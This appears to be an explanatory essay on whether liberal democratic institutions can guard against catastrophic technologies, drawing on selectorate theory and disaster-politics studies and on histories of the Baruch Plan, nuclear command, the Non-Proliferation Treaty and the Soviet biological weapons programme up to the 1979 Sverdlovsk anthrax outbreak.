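# Whether liberal institutions can safeguard against the risks of transformative technology

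## What liberal institutions are supposed to do about dangerous technology

Liberal institutions are competitive elections, limits on government, individual rights, independent courts and markets under law. They took shape long before anyone could destroy a city with one bomb. Since 1945 governments and firms have built, or come close to building, technologies that could kill or subjugate so many people that recovery would be impossible. The first was nuclear weapons, followed by engineered diseases and then frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Political scientists, economists and philosophers disagree about whether institutions that developed around ordinary politics can manage dangers this large.

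The disagreement is about three claims. The first is that liberal institutions are necessary for managing such technology, because other arrangements give rulers too little reason to keep the public safe. The second is that these institutions are fragile, so a country that relies on them may lose them when it needs them most. The third is that authoritarian states with stagnating economies are especially likely to misuse advanced technology. These claims are independent. A critic who thinks elections make governments short-sighted may still fear a declining dictatorship with missiles. Those who think liberal institutions are necessary have more reason to worry if the institutions are also fragile.

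A transformative technology changes the economy or the balance of power as much as industrialisation or nuclear weapons did. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of comparable size, such as an unending tyranny. Lock-in means that nobody can replace the rulers or values in force any longer. The hazard rate of a disaster is the probability per year that it happens, if it has not happened yet. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one such disaster in a century is about 63 per cent, so an institution meant to protect people has to keep the rate low for decades, through many changes of government.

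The rule of law means that independent courts enforce public rules that bind rulers as well as citizens. Democratic backsliding occurs when an elected government gradually weakens elections, courts or rights. A coordination tool, such as inspection, a contract, liability or a treaty, helps parties make and keep an agreement.

### Democracy, liberalism and state capacity

In *Towards a longtermist framework for evaluating democracy-related interventions*, Barnes and Buhl (2021) split liberal democracy into seven features instead of treating it as one thing that a country has or lacks. They rated the ideal level of each feature for the very long run, on a scale that ends at 10, after considering its effects on war between great powers, authoritarianism and the spread of dangerous information, among other things.

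| Feature | Meaning | Ideal level | What weighs on the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive democracy | Free and fair elections whose results take effect peacefully | 7 | Its worth depends on the alternative: autocracy looks worse, rule by experts might not |
| Accuracy | The voting system turns voters' preferences into a matching set of representatives | 8 | Less accurate systems may have other merits, such as stability |
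| Responsiveness | Policy follows voters' preferences | 6 | Voters may be ill-informed, or may want war or a strongman |
| Participation | People vote and take part in decisions in other ways | 8 | Less is gained where voters are ill-informed |
| Voter competence | Voters know the issues and reason well about them | 10 | Harm from it is hard to imagine |
| Liberalism | The rule of law and individual rights limit the government | 8 | Dangerous knowledge spreads more easily, and dangerous people are harder to find and prosecute |
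| Inclusion | Most of those whom a decision affects have a say, or at least count | 9 | Much depends on whom or what a society includes |

These numbers are guesses. Barnes and Buhl wrote the essay in about three weeks as a first research project, and they warn that the right levels vary with the country and the subject. Their reasoning is more useful than the figures. They set most features below 10 because a feature that lowers one danger can raise another, or because its effect depends on something else. Responsiveness is lowest for the second reason, since the safety of a government that does what voters want depends on what they want. Barnes and Buhl also distinguish voters' goals from the means voters favour. An independent board of experts, such as a central bank, may serve those goals better than politicians who copy the public's views about means. The same argument could apply to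 a nuclear or biological safety agency.

The split also narrows an old dispute about how much democracy is desirable. Several writers have argued for somewhat less, including the economist Garett Jones in *10% Less Democracy*. Barnes and Buhl point out that these writers mostly object to elections and responsiveness, which is not an argument against courts and rights.

State capacity, a government's ability to collect taxes, gather information and enforce its decisions, is a separate matter. Barnes and Buhl leave their version of it, a government's ability to achieve its stated goals, off the list of seven. A capable dictatorship can shut a dangerous laboratory overnight or run one in secret, and a democracy with honest elections may have too few inspectors to know which laboratories exist. Comparisons between countries can easily miss this distinction because many rich democracies have elections,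 rights and capable officials, and a good safety record could come from any of the three.

### Removing bad rulers without bloodshed

One reason to expect safety from liberal institutions is that they can correct errors. The philosopher Karl Popper defended democracy on this ground in 1945, since citizens can remove bad rulers and reverse bad policies without a civil war. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib restate the argument for a future of advanced AI and space settlement.

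Goldstein and Salib argue that voters only have to notice when things are going badly and vote out whoever is in charge, without knowing in advance which policy is best. This is their reply to the objection that an ignorant public will choose badly because a single vote almost never decides an election, which leaves hardly anyone with a reason to study policy. The losers accept the result because they expect to win another time, which makes every policy provisional. The institutions themselves can be revised in the same way, since legislatures can rewrite laws and voters or their representatives can amend constitutions.

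The ability to change course should be more valuable with a new technology, because nobody knows beforehand which rules will work and the range of possible outcomes is wider. Goldstein and Salib add that without regular transfers of power, a bad policy could last much longer in future, for instance under dictators who live far longer than people do now. They also draw a historical parallel. Marx saw real dangers in industrial capitalism and predicted a crisis, and liberal states responded with property rights, wider democracy and eventually the welfare state, none of which he could have worked out in detail beforehand.

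The parallel is limited because industrial societies survived their terrible mistakes and corrected them. Elections can correct only mistakes that people can see, survive and undo, which rules out human extinction. They can still help society respond to earlier warnings, such as accidents, near misses and smaller disasters, provided these occur and the public hears of them. Unending dictatorship is also an existential catastrophe, and elections prevent it more directly, as long as they keep replacing rulers peacefully.

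### Why a ruler with many supporters buys public goods

The other reason for confidence concerns what rulers must do to keep their jobs. It doesn't depend on learning, and it holds even if every politician is selfish. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues set out this idea, which political scientists call selectorate theory, in *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (2001) and developed it at length in their book *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003).

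The selectorate is everyone who has a chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters. The winning coalition is the smaller group whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate for his successor was 197 barons and the pope. Saddam Hussein's Iraq had universal suffrage and so a huge selectorate, but his rule depended on the Republican Guard and his own clan. In a democracy, the winning coalition is a large share of the voters.

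A ruler can reward supporters with private goods, such as contracts, jobs and permission to steal, or with public goods, such as clean water or national defence, which reach everybody. Suppose the ruler of a country of 100 people has 100 units to spend. If the ruler spends them all on a public good, every person gets a benefit worth 4 units. If the ruler spends them all on bribes, the supporters split the 100 units equally.

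| Size of winning coalition | Bribe per supporter | Public good per supporter | What the ruler buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 4 | Bribes |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | Bribes |
| 25 | 4 | 4 | Either |
| 51 | about 2 | 4 | The public good |

The break-even coalition size is the budget divided by what the public good is worth to one person, here 100 ÷ 4 = 25. In a larger coalition, each member's bribe is worth less than the public good. The public good is worth 400 units to the whole country and the bribes only 100, but the ruler's choice doesn't depend on these totals. The ruler with five supporters deprives the other 95 people of 4 units each, 380 in all, and can do so because they cannot remove him.

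Small coalitions also make supporters more loyal. A challenger may promise the ruler's five supporters the same 20 units each, but once in power he can choose his own five from all 100 people. A supporter who defects then has a 5 in 100 chance of a place, worth 1 unit on average. The challenger would also drop any promise of better policy, since he too would need only five supporters. So the old ruler can keep his five loyal by giving them a little over 1 unit each, and keep most of the budget for himself. With a coalition of 51, a defector's odds are about even, and he gets the public good whoever rules. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that leaders of large coalitions work harder at policy and lose office more often, while bad policy often helps autocrats stay in power.

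Coalition size is similar to democracy but not identical. India's elections are free and competitive, but in many constituencies a local patron can deliver a block of votes, so a party has to please the patrons more than the voters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore scored India at 0.75 out of 1 for coalition size, against 0.90 to 0.95 for democracy in most years. Singapore under Lee Kuan Yew scored higher for coalition size (0.75) than for democracy (0.40).

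### Safety as a public good

Protection from disaster is a fair example of a public good, because a flood wall or an early warning helps a leader's supporters and opponents alike. In *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, Quiroz Flores and Smith (2013) studied whether leaders suffer politically for failing to provide it. They followed 1,111 national leaders between 1961 and 2004 and estimated how disasters such as earthquakes, storms and floods, and the deaths in them, changed the rate at which leaders lost office.

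A death toll of 10,000 nearly doubled that rate in the countries with the largest coalitions but made almost no difference in those with the smallest. Autocrats were hurt by the mere occurrence of disasters. Five in a year raised their risk of removal by about 20 per cent, whereas five disasters without deaths slightly helped a democratic leader. Quiroz Flores and Smith attribute the effect on autocrats to disasters bringing together crowds of angry, displaced people. After Cyclone Nargis struck Burma in 2008, the army broke up survivors' camps within a week.

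This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but it has some weaknesses. A toll of 10,000 is rare in democracies (about one country-year in 500), so the doubling depends heavily on the shape of the statistical model. The measure of coalition size also tracks ordinary democracy scores closely, and political scientists have argued over whether the two can be distinguished in the data. Quiroz Flores and Smith got similar results when they substituted one for the other, which makes the finding more robust but leaves open whether the effect comes from the size of the coalition or from a free press and independent courts.

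Quiroz Flores (2018), in *Protecting People from Natural Disasters*, argues that autocrats protect the public on a large scale when members of their own coalition are exposed. If a technology threatened all 100 people in the example with death, and protection were therefore worth 30 units to each, the break-even coalition would drop to between three and four people, and even the ruler with five supporters would pay for safety. The gap in protection between regimes should therefore be widest for dangers that fall on outsiders, such as fallout over a distant province, and narrowest for dangers that would also kill the ruler's supporters, though it will narrow only if the ruler believes the warning and has no private shelter.

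Whether a ruler hears warnings about a dangerous technology is a political question. Free information and free assembly are public goods, but they also help people organise a revolt. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith model rulers under threat of revolution, who may either appease the public with more public goods or suppress the ones that help people organise. The ruler's choice depends partly on where the government's money comes from. A ruler who silences engineers and journalists to stay in power may therefore miss news of a danger that he would have wanted to avoid.

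### Rare disasters and people not yet born

Both mechanisms depend on what supporters notice and value, so they can fail when supporters underestimate a risk or when the benefits go to future people. Suppose the public good worth 4 units is protection against a disaster that has a 1 in 10 chance of happening and would leave each person 40 units worse off. If voters treat the chance as 1 in 100, they value the protection at 0.4 units, and the break-even coalition rises to 250 people in a country of 100, so no ruler would provide it, however democratic the country. Similarly, if three-quarters of the original 4 units goes to people not yet born, the living value the protection at 1 unit each, and a ruler who needs 51 supporters does better by giving each a bribe of about 2 units.

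*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 U.S. counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief money after a disaster, but on average did not respond to money spent beforehand on preparedness, such as flood protection or hurricane planning. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in all.

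They suggest several explanations. Relief is paid to individuals and makes the news, while preparedness is mostly a public good. A levee may not prevent a flood until after the president who funded it has left office, and even then nobody sees the flood it prevented. These obstacles to preparedness would all be greater for a technological catastrophe that has never occurred.

Not everyone accepts that voters are the problem. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises 2022 research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found more public interest in preparedness than legislators assume. Both findings can be true, because people can favour a policy without basing their vote on it. But if legislators have misread the public, that would be easier to fix than public indifference.

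Healy and Malhotra find that voters ignore prevention, but Quiroz Flores and Smith find that democratic leaders suffer politically when many people die. Both are probably right, but about different moments. Voters punish leaders for deaths once they have happened, so a leader who expects a flood every few years has reason to prepare. A leader has less reason to prepare for a disaster that may come once in a century, or only once, because they will probably have left office before it happens.

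Markets also neglect future generations. Goldstein and Salib concede that asset prices reflect the preferences of people trading today, who usually care little about the distant future. They hope that people will have a selfish reason to look further ahead once they live much longer, but that doesn't help until they do. These failings don't make dictators better at protecting future generations. A dictator who expects to rule for thirty years may plan further ahead than a president with a four-year term, but the small-coalition argument implies that he plans for himself and his few supporters.

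### Open societies and dangerous knowledge

The remaining doubt is whether freedom itself adds to the danger. Free speech and free inquiry let scientists discover more and tell more people, including about ways to do great harm. Barnes and Buhl consider this the main drawback of liberalism. Even if nobody who learns a dangerous technique means any harm at first, the chance of a disaster grows with the number of people who know it. Limits on searches and arrests then make it harder to find the few who do mean harm. Some writers infer that if weapons became cheap enough, the world would need surveillance of everyone.

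Liberal states already limit openness and privacy in some cases. They classify military information, protect trade secrets and let the police search a home with a judge's warrant, and few people think these practices make a country illiberal. A state could ban publishing the genetic code of a deadly virus and still strongly protect political speech. The main difficulty is knowing what to restrict before it becomes public, since a discovery may look harmless until someone finds a dangerous use for it.

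Openness also speeds up the search for defences. Barnes and Buhl expect liberalism to increase intellectual progress in general, and they think its effect on existential risk depends on the order of discoveries. A free exchange of ideas lowers the danger if vaccines, detectors and safety methods arrive before the weapons they guard against, but raises it if the weapons arrive first. Elections and courts do little to determine that order.

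## Atomic weapons and the failed plan for international control, 1945–1970

The United States destroyed Hiroshima with an atomic bomb on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki with another three days later. In November the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no adequate military defence against atomic weapons was possible and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. American voters had no say in the bomb's development, because the government had hidden the project from them and from nearly all of Congress.

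Many thinkers now doubted that sovereign states could survive their own technology. A state's most basic job is to protect its people from attack, which used to mean stopping an enemy before he reached the cities. If a few bombers could get through and destroy those cities, a government could only threaten to do the same in return. Its people's lives would then depend on the judgement of foreign rulers they could not vote out.

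The philosopher Bertrand Russell concluded that only a world government could prevent catastrophe. In his 1950 essay "The Future of Mankind", he gave three possible outcomes for the century: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after an enormous loss of population, or a single government with a monopoly of all the major weapons. He preferred American to Soviet leadership of such a government because he expected it to leave more freedom of thought. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he for a time wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war as part of his plan for peace. A listener at one speech remembered him recommending an atomic attack before the Soviet Union had its own bomb. Russell's plan would have reduced the danger of war but risked locking in a tyrannical world government.

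The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb and had just joined the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, thought no single measure could make technology safe. In "Can We Survive Technology?" (1955), he argued that industrial countries had long coped with more powerful machines by spreading their activities over more territory, and had now run out of room. He expected similar trouble from automation and from deliberate changes to the climate. He thought banning dangerous research would fail because useful and harmful techniques draw on the same knowledge and nobody can separate them. Safety would have to come from a long series of small, correct decisions, an approach that, like Popper's defence of elections, works only if people survive their mistakes.

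### An authority that would own the dangerous work

In 1946 the U.S. government proposed an international authority over atomic energy, a more limited idea than Russell's world government. Stalin had agreed the previous December to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the State Department needed a plan to put before it. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee that assigned the work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company. The consultants included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that built the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out what became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal plan.

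The consultants believed that a ban backed by inspectors would not be enough, because the same uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, and an inspector at a national plant would have to judge what its engineers intended. They proposed taking the dangerous work away from states. As Zaidi and Dafoe describe the plan, an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own the world's uranium mines, refineries and plants for making bomb material. Countries could still run power stations and do research, under licence and inspection. Any national plant doing the work reserved for the Authority would be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to judge its purpose.

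The Authority would also do its own research, including on explosives, so that its staff could recognize a secret bomb project. If the law failed, the last safeguard would be mutual fear. The Authority's plants would be spread across many countries in a rough balance, so if one government seized the plants on its soil, others could seize theirs, and nobody would gain much of a lead.

The plan had technical and political gaps. It relied on "denaturing", which meant mixing reactor fuel with another form of the same element to make it useless for bombs. Other scientists soon objected, correctly, that this would not work reliably. The consultants also did not settle whether the existing American bombs would be destroyed or go to the United Nations.

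Under the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the United States would give up its atomic advantages in stages, beginning with information and raw materials and ending with explosives. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by up to a year. The report set no date for the United States to stop making bombs and left that decision to the American government under its constitution.

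Barnard and colleagues favored international control partly because they thought that American political institutions, and the country's reluctance to start wars, would put it at a disadvantage if others could attack by surprise. A democracy might therefore be the weaker party once other countries had the bomb, even though the American monopoly looked like a strength in 1946.

### Baruch's terms and the Soviet answer

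President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch did not want merely to present other people's work. He kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private firms, and he added penalties for violations. According to a history on OSTI, a U.S. Energy Department website, the consultants had deliberately said nothing about enforcement because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union.

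Baruch presented his plan to the United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. Williams (2005) calls the plan revolutionary, and its demands on states were unusual. Baruch proposed fixed penalties for having or using a bomb, having or separating material fit for one, seizing the Authority's property, obstructing its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). No country could use its veto to escape punishment. Any of the five great powers could otherwise have protected itself, because the United Nations Charter let the Security Council impose penalties only if all five agreed.

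Baruch argued for dropping the veto because there would be little time for debate if a country seized an Authority plant. He said that such a country might need only 12 months to make a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret, while one starting from nothing might need several years. The delegates received the speech warmly, but Time reported that many of them privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

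Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks, then arrange controls.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The Authority owns mines, refineries and dangerous plants | The Authority owns or manages dangerous plants, and private firms do more of the mining and refining | No international ownership |
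| Inspection | The Authority inspects and licenses the remaining national work | The same, starting with a survey of raw materials | A committee under the Security Council checks that states comply |
| Punishment | Left open | Fixed penalties, with no veto | Each country's own laws, with the veto kept |
| American bombs | Given up in the last stage, with no date | Production stops and bombs go once the controls work | Destroyed within three months |

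Much of the argument was about the veto, which was probably the least important issue. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the other countries could respond as they liked, up to declaring war, whatever the Charter said. A United Nations vote could not have forced the Soviet Union to give up a bomb without a war. But the clause removing the veto alarmed the Soviet government because the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected the United States to control the new organisation in practice.

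The order of steps was a harder problem. Wallace compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium supplies. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to disclose both before the United States gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since Washington could have studied the survey of Soviet uranium and then withdrawn. Gromyko's order put the risk on the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs before it had any way of knowing what was happening inside the closed Soviet Union. The United States could have built more bombs in time, whereas the Soviet Union could not have made the location of its mines secret again.

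In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses Stalin's papers to trace the last months of negotiations in 1946. In October Skobel'tsyn warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system. At the end of December ten members of the atomic energy commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and by 1959 the world had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

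### Secrecy, American terms or mutual distrust

The explanation most favourable to liberal institutions is that Soviet dictatorship made the plan fail. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and firmly opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Inspectors free to go anywhere threatened a regime that depended on controlling what people knew. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that "Stalin would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". Stalin did approve inspection in November, but that does little to weaken this explanation. Holloway thinks Stalin wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly, and doubts that he thought an agreement possible or even desirable.

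Zaidi and Dafoe find that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had in the plan for international control and, like the Soviet government, was negotiating for propaganda. People in wartime Washington had joked about the Soviets' lack of technical skill, and many officials saw no hurry to compromise because they expected to keep the atomic monopoly for years.

Secrecy made the monopoly look more useful than it was. In January 1946, a group of American war planners assumed they had 196 bombs, when the country had about seven. Truman was shocked to learn in 1947 how few there were. Some of the trouble came from democratic politics. The negotiator, chosen to please Congress, knew little about the subject, and the scientists who might have improved his plan were busy lobbying over a domestic atomic energy law.

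Better negotiators might still have failed, because inspections thorough enough to find a secret bomb factory would also have shown an enemy where to bomb. This fear was realistic in 1946, since several American generals and newspaper columnists favoured a preventive war in the years before the first Soviet test. Even a freely elected government in Moscow would have had the same military reason to hide its plants while only the United States had the bomb.

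Britain and France, both democracies allied to the United States, built their own atomic bombs. Britain tested one in 1952 and France in 1960. Truman had disregarded a secret wartime agreement to share atomic work with Britain. These liberal governments did not trust each other enough to leave the weapon in one ally's hands. But they did not aim their bombs at each other, so shared institutions, or at least shared interests, seem to have removed much of the danger even though the bombs remained.

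Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the talks had more than enough reasons to fail, and that better policymaking would not have saved them. This seems right, though it rests on a single case and mostly on American records. The conflict over Europe and the American monopoly on the bomb would have made agreement difficult for any two governments. Stalin's rule made it harder, because inspection threatened his hold on power as well as his weapons. One historian they cite speculates that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. The failure is therefore some evidence that dictatorship obstructs international control, but only weak evidence that democracy on both sides would have been enough to secure it.

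### The bomb inside a democracy

While the talks went on, Congress had to decide who would control the bomb at home. A bill with military backing came before it in October 1945. Many scientists opposed that bill and supported a rival one from Senator Brien McMahon, which became the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. The Act gave the plants and the bomb material to a commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. It also set up a joint committee of Congress to oversee the commission, and it allowed the armed forces to have bombs only when the president directed it.

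The same law restricted information about making atomic weapons until officials chose to release it, and allowed the death penalty for the most serious betrayals. It also ended most atomic cooperation with Britain. The secrecy hampered the government's own staff. Curtis LeMay, then a senior air force planner, complained in 1946 that the air force could hardly plan for atomic bombing because it knew so little about the number and nature of the bombs.

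Openness was dangerous too. In August 1945 the army published a semi-technical account of the bomb project, partly to define what scientists could safely discuss. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies, and the account helped the Soviet programme.

Control over the use of the American bomb narrowed to the president. After Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody drop another bomb without his express authority, and in 1948 his government made presidential control formal policy. This strengthened civilian control by keeping the decision away from generals. But long-range missiles, which can reach another continent in about 30 minutes, later left no time for Congress to meet, and American law does not require the president to obtain anyone's agreement before ordering a launch.

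The political theorist Daniel Deudney argues that nuclear weapons are despotic by nature. Doyle (2013), in *Liberal democracy and nuclear despotism*, explains his reasoning. A nuclear attack leaves so little time that every nuclear state must settle beforehand who will decide on the response, and it gives that decision to one person. The people who would die have no representation in the decision. The state is a monarchy in this one matter, whatever its constitution says, and one person's error or corruption can start a nuclear war.

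Deudney also argues that the spread of bomb material would threaten civil liberties, because governments would watch their own citizens more closely to keep it from terrorists. He infers that liberal states can stay liberal only if the world keeps strong controls on nuclear material. Doyle adds the example of the 1950s, when Senator Joseph McCarthy and his allies turned a real problem of Soviet spying into a campaign against supposed communists and homosexuals that violated privacy and fair procedure on a large scale.

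Yet Deudney concedes that the United States did not become a despotism, and that elections, courts and legislatures still strongly restrain the leaders of nuclear states. One reason is that deterrence has required less of society than the world wars did, since a government that relies on missiles does not have to impose mass conscription or take command of all industry.

Several episodes in the American programme support this reply. War-weary voters wanted the troops home after 1945, and Truman and other politicians responded to them, which helps explain why the generals did not get the preventive war they wanted. In 1960 members of the joint committee toured bases in Europe, found American nuclear weapons under weak guard on allied aircraft, and pressed for electronic locks, which President Kennedy ordered in 1962. Newspapers reported radioactive fallout from tests, and public alarm helped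 bring about the 1963 treaty banning tests in the atmosphere. In 1971 a federal court made the Atomic Energy Commission take the environmental effects of nuclear power plants seriously, though judges mostly did not intervene in weapons policy.

Public opinion was not always a restraint, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that American support for a preventive war grew appreciably after 1950. The restraints that did exist all worked slowly, on budgets, tests, safety or policy, and none applied in the half-hour that concerned Deudney. The reply therefore rebuts the claim that nuclear weapons must destroy a republic's ordinary politics, but not his point about the launch decision.

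### A treaty that left the powerful their weapons

After China tested a bomb in 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union found a common interest in preventing the further spread of nuclear weapons. They negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. All other members promised not to acquire any and to let international inspectors check their civilian nuclear work. In return they gained access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise, in Article VI, that every member would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

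This bargain avoided the problem that had defeated the Baruch Plan, because neither superpower had to disarm first or open its weapons plants to the other. Trager (2022) observes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that arms control generally does not happen when it limits the power of the powerful. When only a few states may keep a weapon, they have a selfish reason to stop others from getting it, and they can offer protection to countries that go without it. The bargain could therefore work without the Soviet Union becoming liberal.

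Doyle argues that the nuclear democracies have violated their own commitment to the rule of law by keeping their arsenals indefinitely despite Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges them to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Trager cites some critics who think that sharing civilian technology helped countries build bombs they would not otherwise have built. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed outside the treaty and armed themselves, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

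Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but far fewer did. The Non-Proliferation Treaty only partly explains this, because American alliances and Soviet control of eastern Europe also kept many countries from building nuclear weapons. In 2026 the treaty is still in force with about 190 members, but nine countries have nuclear weapons, and none of the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers has given them up.

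## Stagnating dictatorships with advanced weapons, 1972–2026

Most of the governments known to have broken treaties on nuclear or biological weapons since 1970 have been dictatorships, among them the Soviet Union, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. Several also had poor or slowing economies. One explanation is that low growth itself makes a dictatorship more likely to misuse advanced technology. Misuse here includes illegal weapons programmes, theft and repression as well as attacks, since states rarely use their most destructive weapons.

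The argument combines five mechanisms. A country whose laboratories discover little can still buy, copy or steal other countries' discoveries, so it can gain dangerous techniques without the institutions that produced them. When its economy stops growing, its ruler can no longer buy support with new wealth and has to take from one group to pay another, and may find it easier to rely on the police. Rulers who gain little from foreign trade and investment have little to lose if a treaty collapses or other countries impose sanctions. A government that cannot afford a modern army may want a cheap weapon that frightens richer enemies. Finally, a government can hide treaty violations for years if the country has no free press or independent courts.

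| Mechanism | Does it require a weak economy? | Does it require a dictatorship? |
|---|---|---|
| Technology arrives from abroad | No, although a weak economy may explain why the country did not invent it | No |
| Force replaces prosperity | Yes, slow growth | Mostly, since voters can remove a government that fails them |
| Rulers lose little if the international order breaks | Yes, poverty or isolation | No |
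| Cheap weapons make up for weak armies | Yes, but weakness compared with rivals is enough | No |
| Secrecy hides violations | No | Mostly, though democracies also keep military secrets |

Only the replacement of prosperity with force depends directly on the growth rate. The others depend on how poor, isolated, weak or secretive a country is, and a poor country can grow quickly while a rich one stagnates.

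### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. The Convention has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another of breaking this promise can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the five great powers have the veto that Baruch had tried to remove from atomic matters in 1946. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain took charge of the treaty's official text.

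Checking compliance is difficult because the same laboratories and skills serve medicine and war. In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, an essay collection from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues cite 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. Of these, 23 had a programme or probably had one, three only considered it, and 18 probably never had one. Suspicion was therefore probably wrong about two times in five. A government that wrongly suspects a rival may start its own programme in response.

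President Nixon publicly ended the American offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, and most of the papers explaining his decision are now open to historians. At about the same time, the Soviet leadership secretly decided to expand its own programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) dates that decision to between 1969 and 1971, and the enlarged programme to about 1972. The dates are approximate because Russia still keeps the documents classified. Outsiders learned most of what they know from scientists and administrators in the civilian part of the programme, where even managers lacked the clearance to learn how the Politburo and the General Staff had reached their decisions.

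The civilian part, Biopreparat, was outwardly a pharmaceutical organisation. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, the whole programme had five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, which worked under cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture. No other nation is known to have run a biological weapons programme of this size. Outsiders did not learn its full extent until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

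Soviet biology was well behind Western biology when the programme began. Zilinskas describes how Soviet bioscientists "played the military card" to bring genetic engineering, a technique developed abroad, into their own institutes. The generals wanted weapons, and the scientists wanted money and permission to do modern research. This is good evidence that dangerous technology can reach a state that did not invent it. The decision also looks less like a ruler's calculated response to decline, because people inside the bureaucracy had their own reasons to promote the programme. Bertherat and colleagues' collection lists such bureaucratic pressures among the general causes of biological weapons programmes, alongside mistaken suspicion of rivals and the hope of a cheaper deterrent than nuclear weapons.

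Secrecy is the mechanism that best fits the Soviet case. The Soviet Union had helped to write the ban, yet it kept a programme spread over dozens of institutes and several ministries largely hidden for nearly twenty years. The wish for a cheap deterrent explains little, because the country already had thousands of nuclear weapons and a very large army. Its rulers also had much to lose from a broken international order, since they had a veto in the Security Council and recognition as one of two superpowers.

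### The release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people began to die of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. The first patient fell ill on 4 April, and doctors confirmed the disease on 11 April. A military microbiology facility known as Compound 19 stood at one end of the affected district. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that the Soviet military did not reveal the nature of the outbreak even to the local health authorities, who might have saved more lives if they had known.

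The authorities still mounted a large response. Medical teams visited patients' homes and gave antibiotics to their households, fire brigades washed buildings and trees, and clinics vaccinated about 80 per cent of the 59,000 people considered eligible. But posters and newspapers warned residents about uninspected meat, and officials at checkpoints seized and burned meat coming from the south. The KGB, the Soviet secret police, confiscated the hospital and public health records.

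Western newspapers reported the epidemic early in 1980. Soviet medical and legal journals then published the official explanation that the victims had eaten meat from infected animals or touched the animals. U.S. agencies blamed an accident at the military facility but had no way to inspect it. In 1988 two Soviet physicians presented the official account at meetings in the United States, reporting 96 cases and 64 deaths. Four of the scientists who later disproved the account attended, and they thought the physicians had made a plausible case but that more evidence was needed.

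Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues got into Sverdlovsk in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and returned in August 1993. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), they reconstructed the epidemic without the hospital files, which were missing. They had a list of 68 dead that officials had compiled from KGB records to compensate the families. They also read gravestones in the part of a cemetery set aside for the victims, studied pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies, and interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead. They identified 66 people who had died and 11 who had survived.

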